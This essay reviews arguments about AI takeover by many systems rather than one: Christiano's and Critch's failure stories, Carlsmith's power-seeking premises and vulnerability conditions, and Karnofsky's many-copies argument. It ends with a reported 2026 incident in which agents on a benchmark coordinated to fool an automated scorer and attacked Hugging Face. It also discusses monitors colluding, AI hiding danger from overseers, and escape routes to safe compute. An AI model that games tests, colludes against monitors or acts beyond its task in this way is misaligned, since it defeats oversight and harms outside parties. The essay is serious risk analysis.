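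Critch assumed that AI and robots could do nearly every job faster and more cheaply than people, including running a company. This brings him closer than Christiano to the replacement premise. He also assumed that firms adopt whatever is most efficient. One reviewer, who ranked the post among the most important on its subject, doubted this because big firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may object to automation. The doubt matters because the process Critch described depends on competition. The reviewer thought more work on the stories could address most of this doubt.

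### The exchange between Christiano and Critch

In the comments under the post, Christiano and Critch argued over whether the production web could form if each company's AI systems did what its owners wanted. Christiano thought it could not. He argued that a company whose AI served its shareholders would also automate fully, join the trading network and invest as much as it could, but the shareholders would still own the proceeds and the machines would spend them as the shareholders wished. If oxygen ran short, the machines would work as hard to secure it as they did to secure electricity for their factories. An automated chief executive that foresaw a disaster would explain the danger to its board and try to get people to cooperate. Christiano thought competition forces firms to produce a great deal but does not determine who benefits in the end.

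Critch replied that AI systems can serve their owners more or less well, and that competition makes them serve less well. He imagined an automated chief executive that at first meets its board regularly to make sure its decisions are what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to stop holding them, even after it warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, which antitrust law may hinder. Critch also warned against treating a nearly perfect system as perfect, because if each of a million steps preserves 99.99% of what people want, almost none of it is left at the end.

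Christiano answered that a system which keeps its board content while drifting away from what they really want is a standard example of misalignment, and what he and his colleagues were trying to prevent. He also thought that firms could afford to look after people. Suppose that investors save 99% of their income on average and one saves only 95%. He estimated that this investor's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew ten-thousandfold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction of income saved, the loss is closer to a third, which strengthens his argument.) Critch agreed that the long-run cost was tiny, but he worried about an earlier period, in which groups that care only about power gain advantages too small to alarm regulators, and others copy them. Christiano asked for a concrete example of how such groups would cooperate better than the countries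 they belonged to, and found Critch's answers unconvincing.

Carl Shulman, another researcher, gave the best reason to think that people could coordinate. Only a few governments would have to agree. He put the economies of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at more than $40 trillion and China's at more than $14 trillion, out of a world total above $130 trillion. These governments have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much weaker reasons than avoiding their own extinction. Honest AI advisers would tell leaders that everyone, including the leaders themselves, would die unless the governments struck a bargain. Shulman admitted that the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks, though he thought this unlikely. Critch put the chance that two or more cultures would compete their way to extinction this century at 10% at least, and the chance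 of a takeover by a single power at about 3% at most.

Christiano's argument about ownership was more convincing. In Critch's story the shareholders end up with nothing, which is hard to explain if the machines work for them, and Critch was willing to call the firms misaligned. But Critch had a good point about why people might accept misaligned systems. Whether they would depends largely on how much it costs to supervise an AI system properly. If it costs little, boards have no strong reason to give it up and governments can insist on it, but if it costs a large part of what automation saves, careful firms will lose to careless ones. The two men disagreed about what the systems would aim at and whether people could cooperate, and neither based his case on a limit to what AI could do.

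Critch revised the story two years later with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist. In the first version, the companies roughly aimed to maximise production, and Christiano had asked why any company would do that. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI, gave the companies a mixture of aims, including profit, size, market share and social status, which the software picked up by imitating human business leaders. This is easier to believe, though it still implies that the software learned the wrong thing. They also left the ending open. In the best case people manage to shut the web down and endure decades of economic hardship, and in the worst they go to war with the companies or die before they can organise a defence. Critch and Russell broke the story into four steps:

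1. AI spreads during a period when it helps the people who use it.
2. Institutions gradually hand control to AI systems, because competition rewards those that work fast and deal with others that work fast.
3. People can't agree on when to slow down or stop, or by how much.
4. Once the web can sustain itself, its companies have no commercial reason to protect people, and they eventually do harm.

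Jan Kulveit and colleagues later made the second step the main subject of their work on "gradual disempowerment". The third step is the one most readers will question.

### Would people notice and correct it?

The obvious objection to Christiano and Critch is that a slow failure would give people time to notice the problem and fix it. Critch and Russell themselves supply some evidence for this. Small amounts of lead in food damage people's minds too slowly for anyone to notice at a meal, but regulators dealt with the problem. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes, and people reversed the damage.

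In 2019, Christiano accepted that people would correct the early problems by improving their measures and banning the worst manipulation. He argued that this would get harder as the world became more complicated. Eventually people would have to use AI to design the corrections, and this AI would also be pursuing something easy to measure. He thought there might be no moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People would be getting richer, and educated observers would honestly disagree about whether the situation was good or bad. A country that slowed down on its own would fall behind economically and militarily.

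Christiano (2021) developed this reply a week after Critch's post in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which imagines a society that handles its problems well. An AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a fraudulent scheme, and a factory's AI colludes with its auditors. People respond by penalising AI systems for any result that later proves false, and by adding more auditors, cameras and other sensors. These fixes work for a long time, but they train the systems to ensure that nobody reports a problem. An absence of reports means an absence of problems only while people understand what is going on. Automated watchdogs give useful warnings at first. Later, people can no longer tell real warnings from false ones, because a program trained to find alarming stories will always find some. In the end, machines take over the sensors and the data, and every report still looks perfect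 even though people are dead or powerless.

Christiano did not present this as his most likely future. In his story, he made alignment harder and society more competent than he expected. He also assumed that only about three years pass between a slightly strange world and the end, though his own guess ranged from three to thirty years. He wrote that a much slower takeoff would make the story significantly less scary, because people would have time to solve the problems. He thus concedes a good deal to the objection, and speed still matters in a world with no leading system. Bostrom's argument required progress to be fast compared with the lag between projects, while Christiano's requires it to be fast compared with people's ability to invent new checks.

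Critch replied that noticing a problem may not be enough. In one version of the production web, people ask their governments to shut it down, but the governments can't do so without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Critch and Russell compared this to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very difficult to close or even regulate. They also gave the example of ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up guarding the trees.

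In a comment on the 2021 post, Shulman had said he thought leaders would treat the danger more like nuclear war, which they have avoided because it would kill them too, than like climate change. The fossil fuel example shows that people can understand a harm for decades without stopping it, but that harm falls largely on others and in the future. Whether leaders act will depend on how clearly they see that they are in danger themselves, and in Christiano's 2021 story, the AI systems that inform them hide that danger.

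### Five answers, and when they were given

| Question | Christiano | Critch |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains power? | A mixed population of AI systems in companies, governments and armed forces | Automated companies that trade with one another |
| Over whom is the advantage measured? | People, including those who supervise the systems | Human workers and managers, and the firms and countries that keep relying on them |
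| What capability does the argument need? | Beating human reasoning at reaching measurable goals; in the second story, also outthinking any monitor | Doing nearly every job faster and more cheaply, and sustaining an economy that people can't shut down |
| Does it need power-seeking? | Only in the second story | No system has to aim at power, but the companies together gain power that nobody meant them to have |
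| What would count against it? | People can still check what AI systems do as the systems improve, and training rarely produces influence-seekers | Firms and countries that keep people in charge compete successfully with those that don't |

The answers in the last row are inferences from the stories, because neither author named a refuting observation in advance. A long quiet period would fit Christiano's story as well as it fits a safe world, because he warned that a society which stops small failures early may never see a medium-sized one. Critch's process leads to the same outcome whichever jobs AI takes first, so the order of automation is not evidence for or against it. Critch and Russell came closest to a usable test when they called for institutions to assess regularly whether humanity could still shut down or redirect the automated economy. If humanity could still do so easily after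 AI had taken over most jobs, they would have to explain why their last two steps had not followed.

Christiano and Critch both wrote before most people had used a capable language model. Christiano published his post on 17 March 2019, about a month after OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write fluent paragraphs but was too unreliable to run anything. Critch published his on 31 March 2021, ten months after the paper on GPT-3 and twenty months before ChatGPT. The worldwide spread of chatbots, without any of them seizing power, therefore can't be why they turned to many systems. They may have been responding to earlier criticism, such as Hanson's, or to the steady progress of machine learning in the 2010s. Critch and Russell wrote three months after the release of GPT-4, and their version still depends on software and robots that can do almost any job more quickly and cheaply than people.

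## Carlsmith, 2021–2025: disempowerment by AI systems in aggregate

Christiano and Critch mostly told stories, and a critic who rejects a story can't always say which part of it is wrong. In April 2021, soon after Critch's post, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the argument easier to dispute by breaking it into premises and giving each one a probability. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of research on AI risk. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out six claims about the period up to 2070:

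1. It will become possible and affordable to build a certain kind of AI system, which he called an APS system.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and together cause, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage.
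5. Some of this power-seeking will scale, "in aggregate", to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Each premise assumes that the ones before it are true. The letters APS stand for three properties:

- Advanced capability means that the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
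- Agentic planning means that it makes and carries out plans to reach objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness means that this model represents reasonably well what the system could achieve by gaining and keeping power over people and its surroundings.

AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, makes plans, but its model covers only a Go board, so it has no strategic awareness.

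Bostrom's superintelligence greatly exceeds people in virtually every field, whereas an APS system might excel at hacking but write poorly. Carlsmith deliberately chose a low threshold. He accepted that it includes some systems that would not be very threatening even together, and he doubted that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. Premise 1 therefore states only part of what he assumed about capability. The rest is in premise 5, which requires the systems to be strong enough to take power and keep it against everyone who opposes them.

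### Disempowerment without a winner

The words "in aggregate" in premise 5 separate Carlsmith's argument from Bostrom's. Carlsmith wrote that the danger is nearly all humans permanently losing power, whether to "one AI system, or many". He pointed out that chimpanzees are powerless even though no single person or institution rules the world. Humans could likewise be powerless while AI systems compete with one another for control.

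Carlsmith thought humanity's position would be tenuous if almost all the most capable APS systems were seeking power in unintended ways while driving most of the world's scientific, technological and economic growth. He cited Christiano's second story as an example of small risks adding up to a catastrophe that no single system caused.

Carlsmith's argument does not require a single dominant AI, but unlike Critch's production web and Christiano's first story, it does require AI systems that seek power. He contrasted such systems with an imagined one that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends electricity to one town when it should supply two. People suffer, but the system doesn't try to stop anyone from repairing it. Carlsmith found it hard to see why people would fail to contain a system that made no effort to keep its power.

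Carlsmith also considered that a system might seek power and fail to get it. A system that outperforms the best individual worker may still lose to a large organisation with the best available technology, including AI that does what its owners want. The system would need computers, money and perhaps factories, and people would be watching for it. Carlsmith expected smaller failures first, which he called warning shots, and thought that people might respond with recalls, laws and treaties. As in Christiano's 2021 story, though, retraining a system might only teach it to avoid getting caught.

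### Five senses of takeoff

Bostrom's case for a single winner depended on the takeoff, but by 2021 people used that word for several different ideas. Carlsmith separated five:

1. In a fast takeoff, capability rises very rapidly.
2. In a discontinuous takeoff, it rises much faster than people would have predicted from past progress.
3. In a concentrated takeoff, one actor or group, which may be an AI system itself, ends up with much more powerful AI capabilities than anyone else.
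4. In an intelligence explosion, AI helps to improve AI, and this feedback makes capability grow explosively for at least some period.
5. In recursive self-improvement, one particular system improves itself, then repeatedly uses its better abilities to do so again.

A takeoff can have some of these features without the others. For example, cheap computers could make AI improve very quickly at every major company at once, at a rate that earlier trends had predicted. This takeoff would be fast but neither discontinuous nor concentrated. An intelligence explosion also doesn't require recursive self-improvement, since many systems could contribute to research that benefits them all.

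In these terms, Bostrom's argument relied on a concentrated takeoff, and he used speed and feedback to explain why one would happen. Carlsmith wrote that serious risks could arise without any of the five, and he did not assume any of them. He still thought they mattered, partly because rapid progress gives people less time to learn from failures. Premise 5 could be true without a dramatic takeoff, though one would make it more likely.

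### How the estimate reaches 5 per cent

Carlsmith multiplied his six credences, or degrees of belief, to get the probability that all six premises are true:

| Premise | Credence, given the earlier premises | Probability that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 20.8% |
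| 4. Failures cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity is disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to 5% and warned readers not to rely on it. When he used low and high values for the premises, his estimate ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. He also noted that AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two to account for this. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new credences for the separate premises.

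Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5 more than halves his total, which would have been 12.8% if he had been certain of the premise. He gave a 13.5% chance to failures costing over a trillion dollars, but thought humanity would more likely than not keep its power afterwards. A trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of the end of human control. To reach even 10% by changing this premise alone, he would have needed to raise it to about 78%.

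Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities and published them. It also paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to collect estimates from 21 superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. The probabilities given for premise 5 ranged from below 1% to 95%.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, gave it 20%. He thought people would have good cybersecurity, control over computing power and help from other AI, so they could correct failures fairly easily unless AI improved explosively or many systems kept up a shared deception for a long time. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave it 95% because he doubted that civilisation would respond adequately. The philosopher David Thorstad gave it 0.5% and was sceptical that disempowerment would be permanent.

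Ben Levinstein, another philosopher, gave 50% and wanted more discussion of the balance of power between AI systems with good aims and those with bad ones. This was a fair complaint, since that balance largely determines whether many small failures add up to disempowerment. Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questioned the gap between premises 4 and 5. He thought there was only a narrow range of capability in which an AI system could do enormous damage but people could still stop it. If he is right, few trillion-dollar failures would leave humanity in charge, and 40% is too low.

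A reviewer's answer on premise 5 can mislead on its own, because it depends on what kind of trillion-dollar failure they have in mind. One anonymous software engineer gave premise 5 a credence of 90% but premise 4 only 10%. The philosopher David Wallace gave high figures for both premises, yet he put the overall risk at 2%, partly because he thought APS systems unlikely by 2070. It is therefore more informative to multiply the two credences, which gives the chance that systems with a tendency to seek power go on to disempower humanity:

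| Forecaster | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| Wallace | 95% | 75% | 71% |
| Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 26% |
| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 13% |
| Anonymous engineer | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 25% | 5% | 1% |
| Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

People who had read the same detailed argument thus disagreed by a factor of several hundred about how likely power-seeking was to end in disempowerment. The structure of Carlsmith's argument showed where they disagreed but did little to resolve the disagreement.

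Some reviewers thought the structure of Carlsmith's argument made the risk look too small. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland preferred to ask whether humanity would reach a state in which catastrophe was extremely unlikely, rather than whether it would avoid a catastrophe, as Carlsmith had asked. That is a harder goal when many developers are building AI, because containing one developer's failure doesn't prevent the next from making the same mistake.

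### Why an easy takeover made the argument short

Premises 3 and 4 rely on instrumental convergence, as Bostrom's argument did. Some critics had objected that most people don't seem to want power very much. Carlsmith replied that few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, because the effort is rarely worth it, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. The example supports instrumental convergence only where power is easy to get, as it would be for an AI system that could beat the whole world with little effort. Power would be much harder to get for a system surrounded by capable rivals.

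Carlsmith later decided that he and others had passed too quickly over the trade-offs an AI system would face if it might lose. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith (2024) called his own report "somewhat guilty" of neglecting them, though he added that he had them in mind when he wrote it. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith (2025) revised the analysis, describing an AI system as choosing between its best "rogue" plan, meaning a plan to gain or keep power in ways people did not intend, and its best alternative.

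Four attitudes affect the choice, along with the system's estimate of its chance of success. Ambition is how much the system values the power it would win, and inhibition is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it. Failure aversion is how much it wants to avoid trying and failing, and satisfaction is how much it likes the alternative. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it. If she succeeds, she will have lied and stolen, and she will spend the rest of her life in hiding under another name. If she fails, she may go to prison. If she doesn't try, she keeps a job that she may or may not enjoy.

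Carlsmith drew this choice as a diagram, but a formula, which he did not give, makes it easier to see why the classic argument was so short. Let p be the system's chance of success. Let S be the value it places on success, after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the path. Let F be the value it places on failure and B the value of its best alternative. A system that weighs outcomes by their probability will go rogue if

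pS + (1 − p)F > B.

Now suppose the system can take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Success is then nearly certain, so p is close to 1 and F hardly matters. With so many paths available, the system can probably find one it doesn't mind taking. If its developers have trained it not to lie, for instance, it may be able to take over without doing anything it counts as lying. The condition then reduces to S > B, which requires only that the system be at least slightly better off in charge. Nearly any goal that requires changing the world could satisfy this.

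Bostrom imagined a system whose only task is to make one paperclip and that takes over the world to make sure it has succeeded. If the system values certainty that the paperclip exists at 1 and is already 99.9% sure, the value of not attempting takeover (B) is 0.999. If takeover cannot fail, the system gains 0.001 by attempting it and has no reason not to. But if people would respond to a failed attempt by destroying the paperclip, the value of failure (F) is 0, and the system should try only if its chance of success is above 99.9%. Carlsmith noted that even a 1% risk of losing the paperclip this way would make the plan much less appealing.

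A greedier system would accept far worse odds. If it wanted as many paperclips as possible and could make a hundred times as many by taking over, it would try with any chance of success above 1%, assuming again that failure left it with none. So under this framework, the possibility of failure isn't enough to show that AI systems would be safe, and arguing that they would be dangerous requires a detailed account of what they want and what their choices are.

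According to the 2024 essay, someone who drops the assumption of an easy takeover has to make a new case on several points. One is what the system would gain. A person might accept a peaceful kingdom but not want it if getting it meant destroying it with nuclear weapons. A system that needs allies may also have to share its winnings with them. Another is whether the system's inhibitions would stop it. If it can win only by hacking data centres and deceiving people, fairly crude training against both might be enough to stop it. The person making the case must also show how bad failure would be for the system and why its lawful alternatives would be worse than the gamble.

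One commenter under the essay thought that an AI system would usually do better by lawful means. He argued that a system that wanted paperclips could sell its labour and buy an enormous number of them, while war would be wasteful and other AI systems with something to lose would resist. If a war did come, he expected coalitions of humans and AI systems on both sides. Another commenter replied that AI systems might also disempower people peacefully, for instance by inventing an ideology that people willingly adopted, and the first accepted that his argument did not cover a lawful transfer of control. A third doubted that a system with alien values would see much worth in anything people would let it do, which would make B small in the formula and the gamble more attractive.

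Thorstad developed his earlier doubts in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which argues that the case for existential risk requires a strong version of instrumental convergence and that none of the leading defences establishes one. He and Carlsmith agree that it isn't enough to show that power would be of some use to an AI system, but Carlsmith thinks this weak claim is nearly enough when takeover is easy.

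The classic argument was short because it assumed that takeover would be easy, and an advocate can keep that assumption without assuming a single AI system. As Carlsmith pointed out, a group of AI systems that could easily coordinate to take over would, like a single dominant system, have little reason to fear failure and many paths to choose from. The same would be true of systems that could each easily break free on their own, if humanity would lose control once they had all done so.

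### Global vulnerability conditions

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024) broadened Bostrom's term “decisive strategic advantage” to cover this wider class of situations, describing such an advantage as roughly the ability of AIs to kill or disempower all humans if they try. He sorted these advantages into four types, including a unilateral type, held by a single AI system, and a type held by a set of systems able to coordinate. In 2025 he returned to Bostrom's definition and introduced a separate term for the wider class.

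A global vulnerability condition, as Carlsmith (2025) defined it, is one in which humanity keeps its power only through some combination of two things. People's active efforts to restrict what AI systems can do must succeed, or the systems must choose not to seek power despite having a substantive chance of getting it. He distinguished these conditions by asking several questions, and a decisive strategic advantage gives the most extreme answer to nearly all of them:

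| Question | Possible answers | With a decisive strategic advantage |
|---|---|---|
| How much control could people lose? | Some, or all of it | All of it |
| Could restrictions still stop the AI? | Yes, if they work; or no, so that everything depends on its motives | No |
| How likely is an attempt to succeed? | It has a real chance, or it is very likely to succeed | Very likely |
| How many AIs have to go rogue? | One, or several | One |
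| If several, do they work together? | Yes, or no | Does not apply |

The last question is whether the failures are coordinated. In a coordinated failure, an AI system assigned to monitor another might approve actions it recognises as dangerous because the two are colluding. In an uncoordinated failure, company A's system goes rogue and people turn to company B's system for help, but that system then goes rogue for separate reasons.

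Carlsmith found it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence would have a decisive strategic advantage if AI improved extremely fast. But he didn't think this was obvious, because the first superintelligence would appear in a world already full of slightly weaker AI systems. Earlier models at the same company would be guarding it, and rival companies would have powerful systems too. He was unsure how much a superintelligence could do against large numbers of fast, easily copied systems that were only somewhat better than people.

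His hope of avoiding one dominant system therefore depends on other powerful systems, and relying on them creates a different vulnerability. People who need ten AI systems to restrain an eleventh are in trouble if the ten side with it or stop following orders. Carlsmith concluded that the wider condition would be much harder to avoid than a single system's dominance, and that the default path to superintelligent agents probably leads to it. He wrote that whether humanity would then lose its power was a further question.

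That further question is harder to answer for several systems than for one. An advocate must explain why bad aims are so widespread, as with Christiano's second story. If the systems cooperate, the advocate must also explain how, and why they would rather make a deal with one another than with people. If they don't cooperate, the advocate must explain why they all go rogue so close together that people can't stop one before the next begins.

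The risk from AI systems in aggregate depends heavily on how closely their failures are linked. Suppose ten companies each build one system, and each system has an even chance of having bad aims. The chance that all ten have bad aims is about one in a thousand if the outcomes are independent, but one in two if the companies all use the same training method and its flaws determine the outcome. Carlsmith expected copies of one model to be very similar in this respect, and thought some correlation was plausible even between systems from different companies that used similar techniques.

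*The polarity problem draft* is more hopeful about a world of many superintelligences. It reasons that if each has a 10% chance of sharing human aims, a tenth of them will share those aims, and humanity may survive if enough of them are friendly. That is better than a 10% chance that a single superintelligence is friendly. But a 10% chance for each system produces a friendly tenth only if the systems' aims are fairly independent of one another.

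### Is the condition too broad?

Carlsmith's claim is weaker than Bostrom's, because every decisive strategic advantage held by an AI system is a global vulnerability condition, but not the other way round. It no longer requires one system to be far ahead, or a takeover attempt to be nearly certain to succeed. It still compares AI with all the opposition it would meet, including people who use other AI systems.

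The definition is loose in two places. Carlsmith gave no figure for a "substantive" chance of success, and a critic who reads it as 1% will find far more vulnerability than one who reads it as 30%. He also counted a situation as vulnerable if AI systems would have dangerous options when nobody actively tried to restrict them, so judging vulnerability means imagining how a highly incautious developer would behave. Many powerful technologies look dangerous by that test. Nuclear weapons already leave much of humanity dependent on safeguards and on a few governments choosing not to use them, yet the world has lived with them for decades. Global vulnerability is therefore a reason for care, but on its own it is little help in estimating how likely a disaster is.

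The condition still excludes a good deal of advanced AI. If every self-driving car malfunctioned on the same day, many people might die, but the survivors could switch the cars off and would still run the world. Carlsmith also listed ways people might restrain powerful agents without depending on other agents. They could use AI systems that don't pursue goals or whose goals extend only a few minutes ahead, software whose properties people can verify, and their own labour and infrastructure. If tests showed that these were enough to contain the strongest agents, that would be strong evidence against his claim about where the default path leads. Carlsmith did not propose this test himself; it is inferred from his essay.

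Some restatements of the premise seem too broad. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which draws on Carlsmith's report, begins its basic argument by claiming that some AI systems will be "sufficiently capable to pose an existential risk". To check this claim, we would first have to decide how much capability an existential catastrophe would take, which is a large part of what the argument is supposed to establish.

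Carlsmith's six premises are easier to test. Researchers can compare AI systems with the best humans at research or hacking, and they can estimate whether failures have cost a trillion dollars. He chose 2070 partly because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or falsified. Premise 5 is the hardest to test because there is no agreed measure of how close a group of AI systems is to disempowering humanity.

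The move from one system to several also depends on how AIs are counted. In 2025 Carlsmith suggested treating each running copy of a model as a separate AI, while admitting that this might have odd results. By that count, a company running a million copies of its best model would have a million AIs, and if they all revolted, it would count as a revolt by many systems. But the copies would share the same training and flaws, and quite possibly the same goals, which makes them much more like Bostrom's single system than like Critch's competing companies.

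## Many copies of one model: Karnofsky's argument and the Hugging Face attack

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy while Carlsmith worked there, based his version of the capability premise on copies of this kind. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he argued that AI systems no more intelligent than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. By "defeat" he meant killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He left the question of motive for later posts and asked readers to suppose that, for some strange reason, people kept building AI systems that coordinated to overthrow them.

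### Winning by numbers

Karnofsky thought Bostrom's case for a superintelligence with extraordinary powers would convince many readers, but he also thought the danger did not depend on such powers. He asked readers to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. People would be right to worry, even if no attacker was cleverer than they were. Karnofsky therefore claimed less than Bostrom about how intelligent any AI will be, but just as much about what AI could do to humanity.

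In Karnofsky's main scenario, the copies get most of their power from people. Companies run hundreds of millions of copies because doing so is profitable. The copies earn money, which pays for more computers, and find ways to run more copies on each computer. Businesses and armies give them control of robots and weapons. Most of the copies behave well in the meantime, just as would-be revolutionaries avoid attacks that are bound to fail.

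People could destroy or switch off the places where most of the computers are, so the copies would first need somewhere safe. They might recruit human allies to rent property for them, make a deal with a government, or use a company's own computers while appearing to do its work. From there they would build up their forces until they could beat everyone else. Karnofsky thinks that keeping human-level AI rare would not remove the danger, because one escaped system could copy itself onto computers that nobody was using for AI.

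Karnofsky thought that anyone who accepted all this should already be worried, before hearing any argument about what AI systems will want, because very few things could end civilisation if they tried. But a group's ability to do so is alarming only if there is some reason to expect its members to have a common aim. Hardly anyone fears that the world's soldiers will join forces against everyone else, though they could probably win, because they serve rival governments and have families among the civilians. With copies of one model, there is a reason to expect a common aim, since they all come from the same training.

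### Where 300 million copies come from

Karnofsky took his numbers from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which uses comparisons with the human brain and other biological systems to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need. Training a model takes far more computation than running it for a day. Once training ends, the developer can use the same computers to run copies.

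Karnofsky assumed that training takes 10^30 operations and that one copy, able to do any intellectual task a person can do from a computer, needs 10^14 operations a second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or roughly 317 million years, which is equivalent to running 317 million copies for one year each. That many copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population, which he put at about 5 billion. They would also outnumber the United States' armed forces, including reserves, by more than a hundred to one.

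Karnofsky assumed that running a copy takes about a tenth of the computation in Cotra's central estimate, and that training takes about ten times the computation she expected to be available in 2036, the early date he chose for the example. With her central estimate for running a copy, the same amount of training computation would support only 32 million copies. But he noted that using all her central assumptions would raise his figure, because she expected training to need much more computation than he assumed.

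The result depends entirely on how much more computation it takes to train a model than to run it, and that gap looks much smaller for the language models of the mid-2020s. These models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as generating one. Suppose a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens, and each copy then generates 50 tokens a second. The computation used for training could generate 90 trillion tokens, enough to run about 57,000 copies for a year. That is less than a five-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. These inputs are only illustrative, and the example leaves out the computation copies need to read text, but it shows that his figure of hundreds of millions of copies in effect assumes a model would need hundreds of millions of years' worth of experience to reach the human level.

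In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents (running copies of a model that each work through a task) in a single set of experiments, a number closer to the smaller estimate. The agents ran for days at most, and the company could presumably have run many more. Developers can also buy computers beyond those they used for training, and Karnofsky called his figure a starting point. A copy that runs around the clock also works about four times as many hours a year as a person with a full-time job. Still, the figure of 300 million copies did not describe 2026, and the models available then could not reliably replace the workers he had in mind.

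### The Hugging Face attack

Karnofsky assumed that the copies would coordinate. In the July experiments, researchers could observe whether copies would coordinate without being asked.

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI can exploit known weaknesses in software, and intended each agent to work alone. Two staff from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents made contact through an internal system that was not designed for messages. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts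 AI models and datasets.

Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Within hours, the group worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But the agents expected an automated scorer to read the records of their work and reject any answer obtained by cheating. So they formed teams to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it, and this effort led to the attack.

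Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR concluded in August that they were mainly trying to understand the scorer. It used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and found that 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it. Fortune's account was still partly right, because 89 also sought solutions or records of other attempts. METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

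The agents divided up the work much as a large organisation would. One issued hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents that had little of their computing budget left and persuaded them to risk failing their own tasks so that the rest could learn something. The agents also coordinated badly sometimes. For example, one invited objections to a risky plan but allowed about 40 seconds for a reply.

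Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR did not know why, but suspected that some outside process had ended the agents' runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

### One AI or twelve hundred?

There were 1,200 AIs if each running copy counts as one, as Carlsmith suggested, or two if all copies of the same model count as one. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and about 5% of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

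Whether to count the copies as one AI or many depends on what one wants to predict. They share their training and its flaws, so their chances of having bad aims are not independent. But each copy reads different things and is in a different situation, so anyone asking whether they can act together has to count them as many.

Whether copies share goals depends partly on whether the goal refers to the copy that has it. Two copies that want the world to contain more paperclips want the same thing, but two copies that each want to pass their own test want different things, even though the same words describe each copy's goal. Copies with goals of the second kind may cooperate when it suits them, but one has no automatic reason to fail so that another can pass.

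The agents at OpenAI started in the second position, with separate tasks, yet they often helped one another without benefiting themselves. METR looked for agents that took help without giving any and noticed none. But the agents did not act as one mind either. One had promised to sacrifice its own task for an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another pressed it to keep its word, arguing that it had already spoiled its own chances and that the result would save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent's reasoning suggests that it gave in.

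The online explainer *Wouldn't humans triumph over a rogue AI* suggests that copies of a model could cooperate without communicating, because each could rely on the others to reason exactly as it does. This requires the copies to face nearly the same choice and to know that they do. In July the agents needed tens of thousands of messages to coordinate, though there were signs that they thought alike. Two agents set up separate message boards about five hours apart, the second without knowing about the first. Two others independently came up with the idea of a personal mailbox.

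Failures among copies are also likely to be linked. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in, although many recognised that it was outside their task. The agents had similar training and could also see what the others were doing, so the figure reflects both causes. One agent justified continuing partly with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". To separate the causes, researchers would have to give many copies the same temptation without letting them communicate. Carlsmith distinguished coordinated from uncoordinated failures. The attack was coordinated in these terms, so it provides little evidence about how often isolated copies would fail together.

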